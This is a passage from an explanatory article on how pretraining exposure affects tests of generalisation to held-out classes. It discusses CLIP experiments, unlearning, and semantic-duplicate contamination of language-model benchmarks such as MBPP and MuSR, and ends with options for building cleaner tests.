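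In both studies, CLIP had still been trained on photographs of the tested classes, with their names. The experiments held out a style, so they can't show how CLIP would do on a class that wasn't in its training data.

#### When partial exposure hurts

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, held out combinations of class and style. They trained CLIP from scratch on photographs of all the classes, added different sets of drawings, and tested it on sketches of one group of classes:

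| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 28.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes not among the possible answers | 36.9 |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

CLIP's accuracy was 16.2 points higher when it had seen sketches of the tested classes in training (44.3% compared with 28.1%). But training on sketches of other possible answers made it slightly less accurate than training on no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP learned to classify every sketch as one of the classes it had already seen sketched. In support of this explanation, accuracy rose by 8.8 points when they used sketches of classes that couldn't be answers.

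### Making a model forget the class

Outsiders can't retrain the original CLIP without a class, because its training data aren't public. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) instead tried to make the trained model forget the target classes. Their *unlearning* method shrinks the weights that matter much more for those classes than for other data. They then adapted the model to the forgotten classes with 1 to 16 labelled images of each.

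After unlearning was applied to CLIP, the 13 existing adaptation methods scored about 55 percentage points lower on average. CoOp, for example, fell from 71.4% to 15.3%. This suggests that the usual few-shot scores depend heavily on what CLIP learned in pretraining, unless unlearning also damaged its ability to relearn the classes.

To check, Kravets and colleagues trained smaller-scale versions of CLIP on ImageNet. Some were trained without the dogs, birds or vehicles, and others were trained on everything and then made to forget one of these groups. The 13 methods scored similarly on both kinds of model, but every score was below 14%, so there was little room for a difference.

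SEPRES, the researchers' own method, did much better and gives a more useful comparison. It scored 34.7% on birds when the model had been made to forget them, but 17.5% when the model had never seen them. Part of this gap may arise because the models trained without birds were also slightly less accurate on other classes. But unlearning probably left traces that a good adaptation method could recover, so a forgotten class isn't equivalent to an unseen one.

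### Language models

Exposure can be harder to detect when a text appears in the training data in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of Olmo 3, a language model, for *semantic duplicates*, which are training items that pose the same problem as a test item, or a more general version of it, in different words. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all the later training data.

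One study found duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, two programming tests. None of the standard filters the team tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Most of these filters match strings of text, so they miss reworded problems.

The team also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. After fine-tuning on texts that resembled MuSR items but weren't duplicates, it was between 65% and 69%. Holding out half of a test therefore gives poor protection if the model has trained on reworded versions of the rest.

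Olmo 3's accuracy on TrueDetective, a related test, hardly changed, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to MuSR. The evidence is weak, though, because the model scored close to chance on TrueDetective throughout.

In a more realistic experiment, for each item in one half of MuSR, the team added four duplicates to every 10,000 training examples, the rate they had estimated for MBPP. All three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than after training without duplicates. But the team duplicated 125 items, so duplicates made up 5% of the training examples, probably far more than a single test contributes to a real corpus.

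### Options and their costs

**Training from scratch on the source** rules out exposure to the held-out classes and takes little compute for CIFAR-100. However, the network will be weaker than a pretrained one, and its shift gap may differ. At web scale, a single CLIP training run in the Mayilvahanan studies took several days on up to eight specialised processors.

**A model can be pretrained without the held-out classes.** *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) describes a transformer pretrained on the 611 ImageNet classes left after removing 389 that resembled classes in CIFAR or Tiny ImageNet. Starting from this network raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 46.9% to 66.9% for one method of learning classes in sequence, and from 32.4% to 68.3% for another. Pretraining can therefore help a lot even without the tested classes.

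One such network can be used for every split of CIFAR-100, because the researchers removed lookalikes of all the dataset's classes from the pretraining data. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) notes that the network is public but the list of removed classes isn't, so a builder who wants to check the list would have to ask for it.

*One-Shot Learning for Semantic Segmentation* (2017) compares pretraining on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with pretraining on the 771 that don't overlap with Pascal VOC. The smaller set excludes the source classes as well as the target classes, so a lower score doesn't show how much exposure to the target classes had helped.

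If the pretraining data are open, the builder can search them for the class names first and then for similar images or texts. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) compares class names with ImageNet's by shared words and by CLIP similarity, counting a similarity above 0.83 as overlap. It found close matches even among classes of satellite images and human actions. Any such threshold needs checking by eye.

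A search can take a lot of computing time. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors to convert 260 gigabytes of text into features. A search also only detects exposure, so the builder still has to drop the exposed classes, report them separately or retrain the model. *TiC-CLIP* (2023) reports that trends stayed the same after models were retrained without the test examples in their data.

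Measuring a pretrained model before any source training shows how much of its final accuracy it already had. CLIP can label an image by comparing it with the class names, so its accuracy on the source and target can be measured before fine-tuning. Suppose it starts at 70% on the source and 68% on the target, and reaches 92% and 74% after training on the source. The final gap is 18 points, but the 74% mostly reflects what the model could already do, because source training added 6 points on the target and 22 on the source.

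CLIP needs descriptive class names. The superclass name "Vehicles 2" means nothing outside CIFAR-100, so the builder should use CLIP to classify images into the 100 fine classes and then map each prediction to its superclass.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to single images by measuring how closely CLIP matched each target image to its correct label before fine-tuning. Accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from almost zero on the worst-matched images to nearly perfect on the best-matched ones. Similarity to the pretraining images was a much weaker predictor of accuracy. All the methods they tested for coping with new styles did poorly on the badly matched images.

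A poor match doesn't prove that the class is new to the model, because the image may be blurred or mislabelled.

Without extra work, the builder can report the model's accuracy on "40 subclasses that were absent from fine-tuning but may have been in pretraining" instead of claiming that it recognises unseen subclasses. The test then measures whether fine-tuning on some classes helps or harms the model's performance on others.

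### Is a test without pretraining worth running?

If every deployed model is pretrained, results from a test that forbids pretraining may matter to few users. Teterwak and colleagues study CLIP because they consider it the more realistic setting. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a broader version of the objection, that developers could include all common tasks in the training data instead of relying on models to generalise. They accept this as a valid aim, but reply that developers should then state it openly, and that interpolating between known examples may work less well in practice than real generalisation.

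The objection is convincing for common classes. Someone who wants to sort photographs of trees has no reason to prefer a network whose pretraining data had no willows. The objection is much weaker for classes that don't exist yet or that hardly anyone has photographed. Kravets and colleagues give the examples of emerging diseases and new types of harmful AI-generated content. No pretraining data include these, so a model's score on willows would probably overestimate how well it would classify them.

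The builder should therefore choose held-out classes that are about as rare in the pretraining data as the classes the system will meet in use. For an app that identifies garden trees, it is reasonable to use an ordinary pretrained model and hold out willows. For a system that has to recognise newly discovered species, it would be better to hold out species that scientists first described after the pretraining data were collected.
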